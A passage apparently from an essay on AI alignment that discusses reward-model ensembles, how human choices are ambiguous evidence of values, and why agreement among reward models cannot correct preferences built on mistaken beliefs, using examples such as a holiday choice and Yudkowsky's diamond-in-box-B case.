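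Coste and colleagues changed the random seed, which produces models that differ by accident, and nothing ensures that their differences match the trade-offs a reasonable person could make. To build an ensemble of this kind, someone would have to choose the weights deliberately, which brings back the problem of deciding what is admissible. Wang presents the proposal as a conceptual exploration and doesn't test it.

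### Present judgments and idealized ones

Human choices are also ambiguous evidence about values. In Wang's example, someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking about it. A reward model that learns only from the choice can't distinguish these cases. If Ana tosses a coin to choose between two good jobs, the model may treat her choice as evidence that she values that job more.

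Even clear preferences can rest on mistakes that extrapolation is meant to correct. Suppose five reward models learn from Fred, in Yudkowsky's example, who wants a diamond and keeps asking for box A because he doesn't know the diamond is in box B. All five will score A above B, and requiring them to agree will only make an AI more confident in giving him the empty box.

A designer could get closer to extrapolation by training each reward model on judgments people made under a different condition. One model might learn from people who had read about caring for a parent, and another from people who had done it for a month. Disagreements between the models would then give some evidence of how different kinds of learning affect a judgment. But people can only report on experiences they have had, so a woman who nursed her father before studying the economics of foreign aid can't report how she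 would have judged if she had studied it first.
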